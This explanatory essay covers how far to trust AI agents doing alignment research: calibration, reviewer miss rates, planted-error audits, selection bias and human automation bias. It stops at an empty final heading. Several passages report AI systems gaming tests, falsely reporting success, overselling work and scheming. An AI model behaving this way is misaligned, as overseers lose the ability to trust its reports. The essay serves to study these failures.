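# How far to trust AI systems that do alignment research

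## What AI systems do in alignment research and what calibrated trust means

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns what a system tries to do, which is separate from how capable it is. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of an aligned system that tries to meet a request but is not capable enough to succeed. Some researchers use the word to mean more than obedience. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), separates goal alignment, which is trying to accomplish the goal the system is given, from value alignment, which is holding to general principles even when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. A modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so researchers have to find out how the model behaves after training it.

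Alignment research produces ideas, proofs and experimental results. AI research agents can help produce all three. These agents are AI systems that carry out research steps, such as reading, coding, running experiments and writing, with little human direction.

For example, AI agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a way to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Their idea was to adjust a model's internal representations while it writes, so that it flatters less, and then train the model on the less flattering answers.

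A proof can be simple. Suppose a model misbehaves in at least one conversation in a thousand, and a tester wants to know how many conversations to sample to be almost certain of seeing a case. An agent can prove that 3,000 conversations, drawn independently and at random, have at least a 95% chance of including one, because the probability that all of them are clean is at most 0.999^3000, or roughly 0.05.

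A researcher might want to know how often a chatbot drops a correct answer when the user objects to it. She describes the test in a paragraph, and an AI agent writes the code, asks the chatbot a few hundred questions with and without an objection, and returns a chart. She then has to decide how far to trust the chart.

### The plan to automate the work

Few people do this research. Transformer estimates that around 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025. In a technical report from August 2026, Anthropic still says that human researcher time is the bottleneck in fixing alignment failures.

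The systems that need aligning are improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Safety research falls behind if people do it by hand while agents speed up AI development.

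The proposal to use AI for safety research as well came before any system could do it. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested aiming for a "minimal viable product" rather than a full solution. In software, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Here it means an AI system aligned and capable enough to do alignment research as well as top human experts. Carlsmith adopts the term in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and argues that anyone who reaches this milestone can do at least as well as human labour alone would have done, and much faster.

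Part of Leike's argument was that machines can work quickly and try many things in parallel. He also argued that evaluating research is often easier than producing it. If so, people only need to recognise a good idea among a hundred candidates, rather than think of it themselves. Leike granted that the plan is in trouble if people cannot tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, even with AI assistance, though he added that human proposals would then face the same problem.

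He also conceded that a system able to do alignment research might speed up AI progress in general even more, because the daily work of the two is so similar. Carlsmith argues that AI systems capable and empowered enough to help meaningfully could also disempower humanity, so developers would need a good deal of alignment before they could safely use them. Transformer describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Leike's partial answer was that the first such system need not be fully aligned and could do useful research without access to the open internet or telling people everything it knows.

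The plan became company policy within months. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building a sufficiently aligned AI system that could help solve all other alignment problems. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, restated the goal as building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". In a podcast interview that July, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected ordinary progress in machine learning to automate the design and running of experiments. He thought alignment researchers would have to work out how to automate choosing research directions and deciding what to do next after each result.

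OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders left, Dataconomy reports, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. Both companies have kept the team's aim. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set target dates for its version, according to The Decoder, planning a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

### Where it stands in late 2026

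OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first date. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company reports strong progress towards the 2028 goal and notes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

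The figures still roughly match the division that Leike drew in 2023. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, while people kept an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. That advantage is shrinking. Anthropic showed models the work leading up to 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session off course, and asked for the next step. Its best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for its best model of November 2025. Because the human choice had room for improvement at these moments, the results are better evidence of improvement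 between models than of parity with people.

The companies' measurements of how good their agents are already depend on trusting AI judgements. A separate Claude judged which next step was better, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, on tasks for which it could find a true outcome. Anyone who relies on these measurements is therefore trusting those judgements too.

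Anthropic ran two studies in 2026 in which AI agents outscored human researchers on alignment problems with a numerical measure of success. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which presents the first study, cautions that most alignment problems are far less neat, and suggests that the bottleneck could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. No laboratory has reached hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in assuring the quality or safety of the research.

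The companies don't describe the underlying problem as solved, either. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, largely to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), an outside critic writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is harsher. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls the companies' plans for using AI in safety research "nebulous" and doubts that, even with such help, the field is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

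### Calibrated trust

Trust in a result is calibrated when a researcher's confidence matches how often results of that kind, checked in that way, turn out to be right. Suppose an agent produces 100 analyses that all pass the same code review, and careful repetition later confirms 70 of them. A researcher who gave each analysis a 70% chance of being right was calibrated, while one who gave each 95% trusted them too much and one who gave each 40% trusted them too little. The right level of confidence depends on both the task and the check, so the same agent may deserve 99% on one kind of work and 50% on another.

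A researcher who knows how confident an AI system is in a result still has to decide whether to use the result. Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Both can happen even when the system is well calibrated. If it gives 70% confidence to each of 100 analyses and 70 of them are correct, a researcher who accepts them all takes on 30 errors, and one who rejects them all loses 70 sound findings.

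How likely a result must be to be right before it is worth using depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the result is right, *B* the benefit of using it if it is, and *C* the harm of using it if it is wrong. Using it is better than setting it aside when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is larger than *C*/(*B* + *C*). For a finding that only decides which experiment to try next week, *B* and *C* may be about equal, so any probability above 50% is enough and a 70% result is worth using. For a decision to release a model, the harm could be 99 times the benefit, which would raise the threshold to 99% and leave a 70% result far below it.

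In alignment, the worst form of over-reliance is a false assurance of safety. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the end product of automated alignment research, an overall safety assessment that combines many findings into a judgement of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. In the paper's model, each generation of agents helps to assess the next, which joins the research workforce if the assessment is good enough. Wrongly accepting evidence can therefore put a misaligned system into use, where it helps to assess its successor. Other sciences often recover from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. In alignment, a mistake could first be exposed when the system is deployed, which may be too late. This lack of feedback also makes calibration hard, because researchers can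 learn how often they are right only if someone eventually finds out which judgements were correct.

Under-reliance is less noticeable than over-reliance because the loss is work that nobody used. In ordinary software, for example, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. In alignment research, the loss is mostly time. A safety team that discards sound agent work, or spends a month checking results that needed only a day, falls further behind capabilities researchers who use the same agents freely. General suspicion reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, while better checks can reduce both.

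### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, outputs and processes

How well work can be checked depends first on the task. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply for the safety of a different model, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the distinction from Leike, treat it as a spectrum. They also warn that fuzzy tasks are not necessarily hard to judge. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, though hardly anyone can state exact rules for doing so. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement on them is systematically wrong.

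Alignment research involves more fuzzy work than capabilities research. An engineer who wants a model to score higher on a coding test can train it and run the test. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model will behave badly once it is deployed with real power cannot find out by letting it try, so she relies on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judges how much they reveal. Work that looks crisp can also require such judgements. An agent told to probe a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, what setting to build and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and each choice affects what the final figure means.

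There are also two ways to judge whether a piece of work can be trusted. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, for instance by checking a proof line by line. Process-focused evaluation relies on what is known about the system that produced the work. For example, a researcher might accept an agent's summary of a long experiment log without opening the log, because that agent's summaries of 200 similar logs were accurate. Carlsmith, who uses the two terms in his analysis of evaluation, observes that real assessments nearly always combine them. Examining the output is most useful for crisp tasks. The fuzzier the task, the more the assessment depends on knowledge of the process, and a track record is good evidence only if the system was not behaving well in order to build that record.

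That last condition fails for a system that is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The following chapters mainly concern agents that are not scheming. Trusting them is still a problem because training can reward work that looks right to its judges whether or not it is right. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes the result in everyday use, where systems oversell their work, leave problems unmentioned and declare a job finished when it plainly is not, mostly on large or difficult tasks. In developers' own evaluations from that spring, collected by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such tasks in 29% of samples. Many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, but reviewers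 who reward whatever gets past them also select for the errors they cannot see.

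## How much a passed check should raise confidence

An agent's result deserves more confidence after it passes a check than before. How much more depends on three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the result was right before anyone checked it, *a* the chance that a right result passes, and *b* the miss rate, which is the chance that a wrong result passes. By Bayes's rule, confidence after a pass is

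*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The top line counts the right results that pass, and the bottom counts everything that passes.

Suppose 600 of an agent's 1,000 analyses are right, and a code review passes 95% of those, or 570. If the review has a miss rate of 20%, it also passes 80 of the 400 wrong analyses, so 570 of the 650 analyses that pass are right, about 88%. With a miss rate of 60%, 240 wrong analyses pass and the figure drops to 70%. With a miss rate of 95%, the review passes right and wrong analyses equally often, so confidence stays at 60%.

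Confidence after a pass also depends on how often the agent's results are right before review. If only 10% are right on some harder kind of task, a pass from the review with the 20% miss rate raises confidence to only 35%.

### Why the miss rate matters most

The same rule is simpler in odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that a pass multiplies the odds of being right by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the chance that a correct result passes and *b*, the miss rate, is the chance that a wrong one does. At 60% confidence the odds are 1.5 to 1, and a ratio of 0.95/0.2 raises them to about 7 to 1. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, raising it from 0.95 can add only about 5% to the odds, while halving *b* doubles them.

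Passing a check that looks strict can therefore add little confidence. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve AI models reviewed 114 pairs of hardware designs. Each pair had one correct design and one buggy one, as confirmed by simulation. The table applies the formula to three of the models, starting from 60% confidence.

| Reviewer | Correct designs rejected | Buggy designs passed | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a rejection |
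|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 97% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 77% | 46% |

A pass from GPT-4.1 should raise confidence no more than a pass from Claude Haiku 5.5, even though GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct designs and Haiku rejected almost none. The main effect of GPT-4.1's strictness was to make its rejections uninformative. Llama rejected many correct designs and also passed many flawed ones.

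Judging work by how convincing it looks is also a kind of check, with a very high miss rate. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives the example of software that reconstructs, from brain activity, the picture a person was looking at. An image generator fills in realistic detail whether or not the brain data contributed anything, so the paper supposes that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do. A realistic image would then raise confidence that the reconstruction is genuine from 60% to 61%. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, a pass raises confidence from 60% to 99%. Fluency in a research report is weak evidence for the same reason as realism in an image, because a model trained to write well also writes well about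 wrong results.

Spot checks often miss false claims because they leave most claims unchecked. In an example from *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), an AI-written document makes 40 claims, two of them false, and a reader checks five at random. Even if she judges those five perfectly, there is a 76% chance that neither false claim is among them. Checking 20 claims would lower that chance to 24%.

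Repeating a check helps only to the extent that its misses are independent. Two rounds of a check that misses each wrong result 20% of the time at random will miss 4% of them, but if the check always misses the same 20%, more rounds don't help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between by letting the miss rate vary across wrong answers. Repetition helps least with errors that the generating model tends to make and the verifier fails to catch.

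### Measuring the miss rate with planted errors

A researcher can estimate *b* by inserting known mistakes into work she believes is sound, giving it to the reviewer without saying where the mistakes are, and counting how many the reviewer misses. She can also submit unaltered copies to measure how often the reviewer objects to good work.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI reviewers on 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. They made four copies of each paper, leaving one clean and planting a few errors in each of the others, for a total of 357. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. On the machine-learning papers, the best AI reviewer caught 81% of the errors, while two small open models built for reviewing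 caught under 3%. A paper that passed AI review may therefore have been checked by a reviewer that misses 19% of such errors or by one that misses more than 97%.

A single reviewer can have different miss rates for different types of error. In the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, missed 20% of the planted numerical errors and 53% of the citation errors. For someone checking whether a paper's numbers are right, the 20% rate is the relevant one, and the overall average would be misleading.

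Human reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports controlled trials in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses inserted into a manuscript.

All of these figures depend on which errors the tester plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) first put mistakes into psychology papers, but the models caught them too easily for the test to be useful. He then started deleting information as well, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. On the final set of 100 errors, the best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. With only 100 errors, the best system's 29 misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 20% to 38%. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so his test gives *b* but not *a*. This matters because the systems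 that caught more errors also tended to make more comments.

A miss rate measured on planted errors may understate the miss rate for errors that AI agents actually make. In Mahmud's data, 42 of the hardware designs had both a genuine bug written by an AI model and an artificial one, made by changing a single operator in the correct code. The twelve reviewers missed the genuine bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that the artificial bugs were easier to catch because a swapped operator is one visible change, while an AI-written bug is part of code generated to look right.

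Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones because the inserted text can fit poorly with the text around it. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write contradictions into conference papers. Human raters read a sample of 50 and found that 34% did not flow coherently from the neighbouring sentences.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the gap to be wide in automated alignment research. One reason is what they call alien mistakes, errors unlike those a human would make. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check the file name. Another reason is the selection for unseen errors mentioned earlier, which they call optimisation pressure.

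This pressure can make the reviewers' miss rate out of date, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 analyses are wrong, 20 with obvious errors that reviewers miss 5% of the time and 20 with subtle errors that they miss 80% of the time. Overall, reviewers miss 42.5% of the wrong analyses. Training then fixes 18 of the analyses with obvious errors. The agent now gets 78 analyses right instead of 60, but nearly all of its remaining errors are subtle, so the reviewers' miss rate rises to 73%. If reviewers pass 95% of the correct analyses, an analysis that passes has an 82% chance of being right. A researcher who accounted for the agent's improvement but used the old miss rate would estimate 89%.

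The best errors for a planted-error test are mistakes that similar agents really made and that someone confirmed by other means. Confirming them takes care. Mahmud found six "buggy" designs that worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before he removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss.

### Picking the best of many

So far we have treated the result under review as a single piece of work. Agents often produce many candidates and report the best one, which inflates the score even if nobody makes a mistake.

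Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good training methods and scores each on a noisy test. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. On a 400-question test where the methods get about 70% right, one standard deviation is 2.3 percentage points, so the top-scoring method will look about 6 points better than it is. If all the methods face the same questions, their scores share some of the same noise, and the overstatement is smaller.

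Usually some methods really are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this case. If *e* is the standard deviation of the noise and *s* is that of the methods' true quality, the top score among 150 methods overstates the winner's true quality by about 2.6 × *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²). With *s* and *e* both at 2.3 points, the winner scores 8.4 points above the average method, and half of that lead is due to noise.

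Retesting the winner on new questions removes the bias. Its first score was its true accuracy plus noise, and it won partly because that noise was in its favour. The noise in the new score had no influence on the choice, so it averages zero.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. When the models compared rewrites on the same 16 questions throughout, their final scores were 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so telling apart gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

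The new questions remove selection bias only if nobody uses them to choose a method. If the agent tests its top 20 methods on them and reports the new winner's score, the bias returns. New questions also don't correct a flawed measure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that when a predictive model does the scoring, any bias in that model remains when the data changes. A grader that gives extra credit for confident wording will do the same on the new questions.

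Selection also raises the miss rate of pass-or-fail checks. Suppose a check passes 5% of wrong results, and an agent analysing an effect that does not exist tries up to 20 independent analyses, stopping when one passes. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a reviewer was 60% confident in a result before the check, a pass on the only attempt would justify 97% confidence, but a pass somewhere in 20 attempts would justify only about 70%. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many attempts the agent made.

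### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The expected harm prevented is (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*C*, where 1 − *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, 1 − *b* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *C* is again the harm of using a wrong result.

Suppose an analysis has a 30% chance of being wrong, and building on a wrong one would waste 40 hours. A review that catches 60% of errors saves 0.3 × 0.6 × 40 = 7.2 hours on average, so it is worth doing if it takes two hours but not ten. A review that catches 5% of errors saves about 36 minutes, even if it looks thorough. False alarms reduce the benefit. If each one causes ten hours of needless rework, a reviewer that rejects 5% of right results wastes about 20 minutes per analysis, while one as strict as GPT-4.1 in Mahmud's test wastes about four hours.

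*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) weighs the extra effort of a deeper check against the extra errors it catches. In this example, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% is worth at most 0.3 × 0.2 × 40 = 2.4 more hours of checking. In the paper's model, even a perfect check of the input does little if most errors arise in a later step.

A researcher can also use a quick check to decide when to run a slower, stronger one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy has two confidence cut-offs: accept the result above the higher one, reject it below the lower one, and run the strong check in between. Suppose the strong check is decisive and takes four hours, a wrong acceptance wastes 40 hours, and a wrong rejection wastes 20. The strong check is then worth running when confidence is between 20% and 90%. In this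 section's first example, with a 20% miss rate, confidence in an analysis that passed review was 88%, so it should still get the strong check. Confidence in one that failed would be about 9%, so the researcher should drop it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Whether people accept the right results is a separate empirical question. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for measuring this in experiments where a person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

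Two rates are needed because an intervention can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but less likely to stick to their own correct answers than if they had seen no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not make people override wrong advice more often (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). An overall score would have shown better reliance, even though people had not become measurably better at telling good advice from bad.

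*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares it with what an ideally rational person would do with the same information. It distinguishes reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

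Suppose an AI and a person disagree on 100 questions. The AI is right on 70 and the person on 30, and there is enough information to tell which is which. If the person accepts the AI's answer in 70 cases picked at random, her level of reliance is exactly right, but she gets only 58 answers correct, fewer than the 70 she would get by always agreeing. All of her loss is discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from misjudging which answers to accept, so telling participants to be more sceptical would not have helped much.

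*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanations help only as far as they let a person verify its answer. It also distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by its strategy. A researcher who accepts a result at 99% confidence has over-relied by outcome if the result turns out to be wrong, though her strategy may have been the best available.

This is a reason for AI research agents to produce output that is easy to check. An agent that reports "the effect holds in all five models" can attach a paragraph of reasoning or the raw result files, but a reader can discover that one model is missing only from the files. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying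 on it less. The study cannot show whether using the evidence made people distrust the AI or distrust led them to use the evidence, but one participant's account suggests the second: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

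## How people misjudge automated help when they review it

How often a human reviewer misses errors depends on her expectations and workload as well as on the type of error. She may catch an error in a colleague's analysis but miss the same error in an AI agent's, because the agent is usually right or because she has ten more of its analyses to read that afternoon. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself.

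### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two types of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's advice even though it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses this definition from Mosier and colleagues.

Suppose an agent summarises the logs of 50 training runs and reports nothing unusual, although one run crashed and restarted with different settings. A researcher who relies on the summary and misses the crash makes an omission error. If the agent instead recommends dropping three runs as faulty, and she drops them even though the logs show they were sound, she makes a commission error.

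Omission errors come largely from how people divide their attention. A reviewer cannot examine everything, so she looks hardest where she expects trouble. After twenty accurate summaries, she expects no trouble in the next one and spends her time elsewhere. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift. The bias is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case as normal.

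People can make commission errors even when the contrary evidence is on the screen. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes participants who opened enough information to see that the aid was wrong but followed it anyway, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing". People who verify more make fewer commission errors, but checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. AI research agents add to the work of checking because they produce so much, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that pressure to review it all quickly will make reviewers even less likely to catch mistakes.

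More accurate aids tend to increase the bias. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its analyses wrong and reviewers miss half of those errors, so five wrong analyses in every hundred get through. A better agent gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers have come to expect it to be right and miss 80% of its errors, so 1.6 get through. The better agent is still safer to use, but reviewers now catch 0.4 errors per hundred analyses instead of five, so their review adds much less confidence in the results.

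Researchers first measured these errors in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared people doing a flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and made recommendations. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to mention, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, shifted the aim from increasing trust to matching it to what the automation can do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, traced both types of error to attention, and found them in experts as well as novices.

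In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For example, if doctors working alone got 20% of cases wrong, they would get about 25% wrong with bad advice.

### Experts with right and wrong advice

Some later experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

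Language models give fluent reasons for their advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, and the difference after adjustment was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

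Participants in that trial could choose whether to use the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it. The trial shows that training and free choice don't remove the problem, but because everyone was trained, it can't measure how much the training helped.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how physicians responded to right and wrong advice from the same AI system. They gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. For each question, the physician answered alone, saw the AI's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

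Physicians switched 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. The 64.6% figure comes from only 48 decisions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

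Such errors also happen outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the incorrect automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, and 10% of the incorrect diagnoses led to unnecessary drugs. But the trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

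For programmers and scientists, the evidence is weaker. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported fewer such bugs, but all of these findings are self-reported. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that subject experts overlooked invented citations when testing a system that answers scholarly questions. It suggests this was because the experts did not know the error was common and had little time to look up references.

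### Trust without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust an AI, using four experiments, mostly with students. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first experiment, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the assigned answers were always right, right half the time, or always wrong.

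When people got feedback after each question, they learned which assistants to trust. Consistently right assistants persuaded them 67% of the time, and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no less likely to be persuaded by an assistant that kept making errors.

Even with feedback, the learning was incomplete. The last question in the first experiment was one the participant felt unsure about, and an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people. Across all groups, participants' confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Participants also could not tell whether a bad assistant was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

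An assistant told to persuade is a harder opponent than an agent that merely errs, but alignment researchers often lack feedback too.

### Measured and felt productivity

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether a developer could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

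Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, predicting reductions of 38% to 39%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Screen recordings also showed more idle time. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown, because the developers were experts in large, mature codebases, where AI could help least.

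The slowdown finding is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The tasks on which AI helps most were therefore missing from the data.

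By spring, METR had surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while estimates of the added value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

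These studies show that a researcher's impression that an agent helps her is weak evidence that it does, even after months of use. To find out, a team has to time its work or count its errors. None of the studies measured whether people accepted wrong results.

### Rejecting good advice

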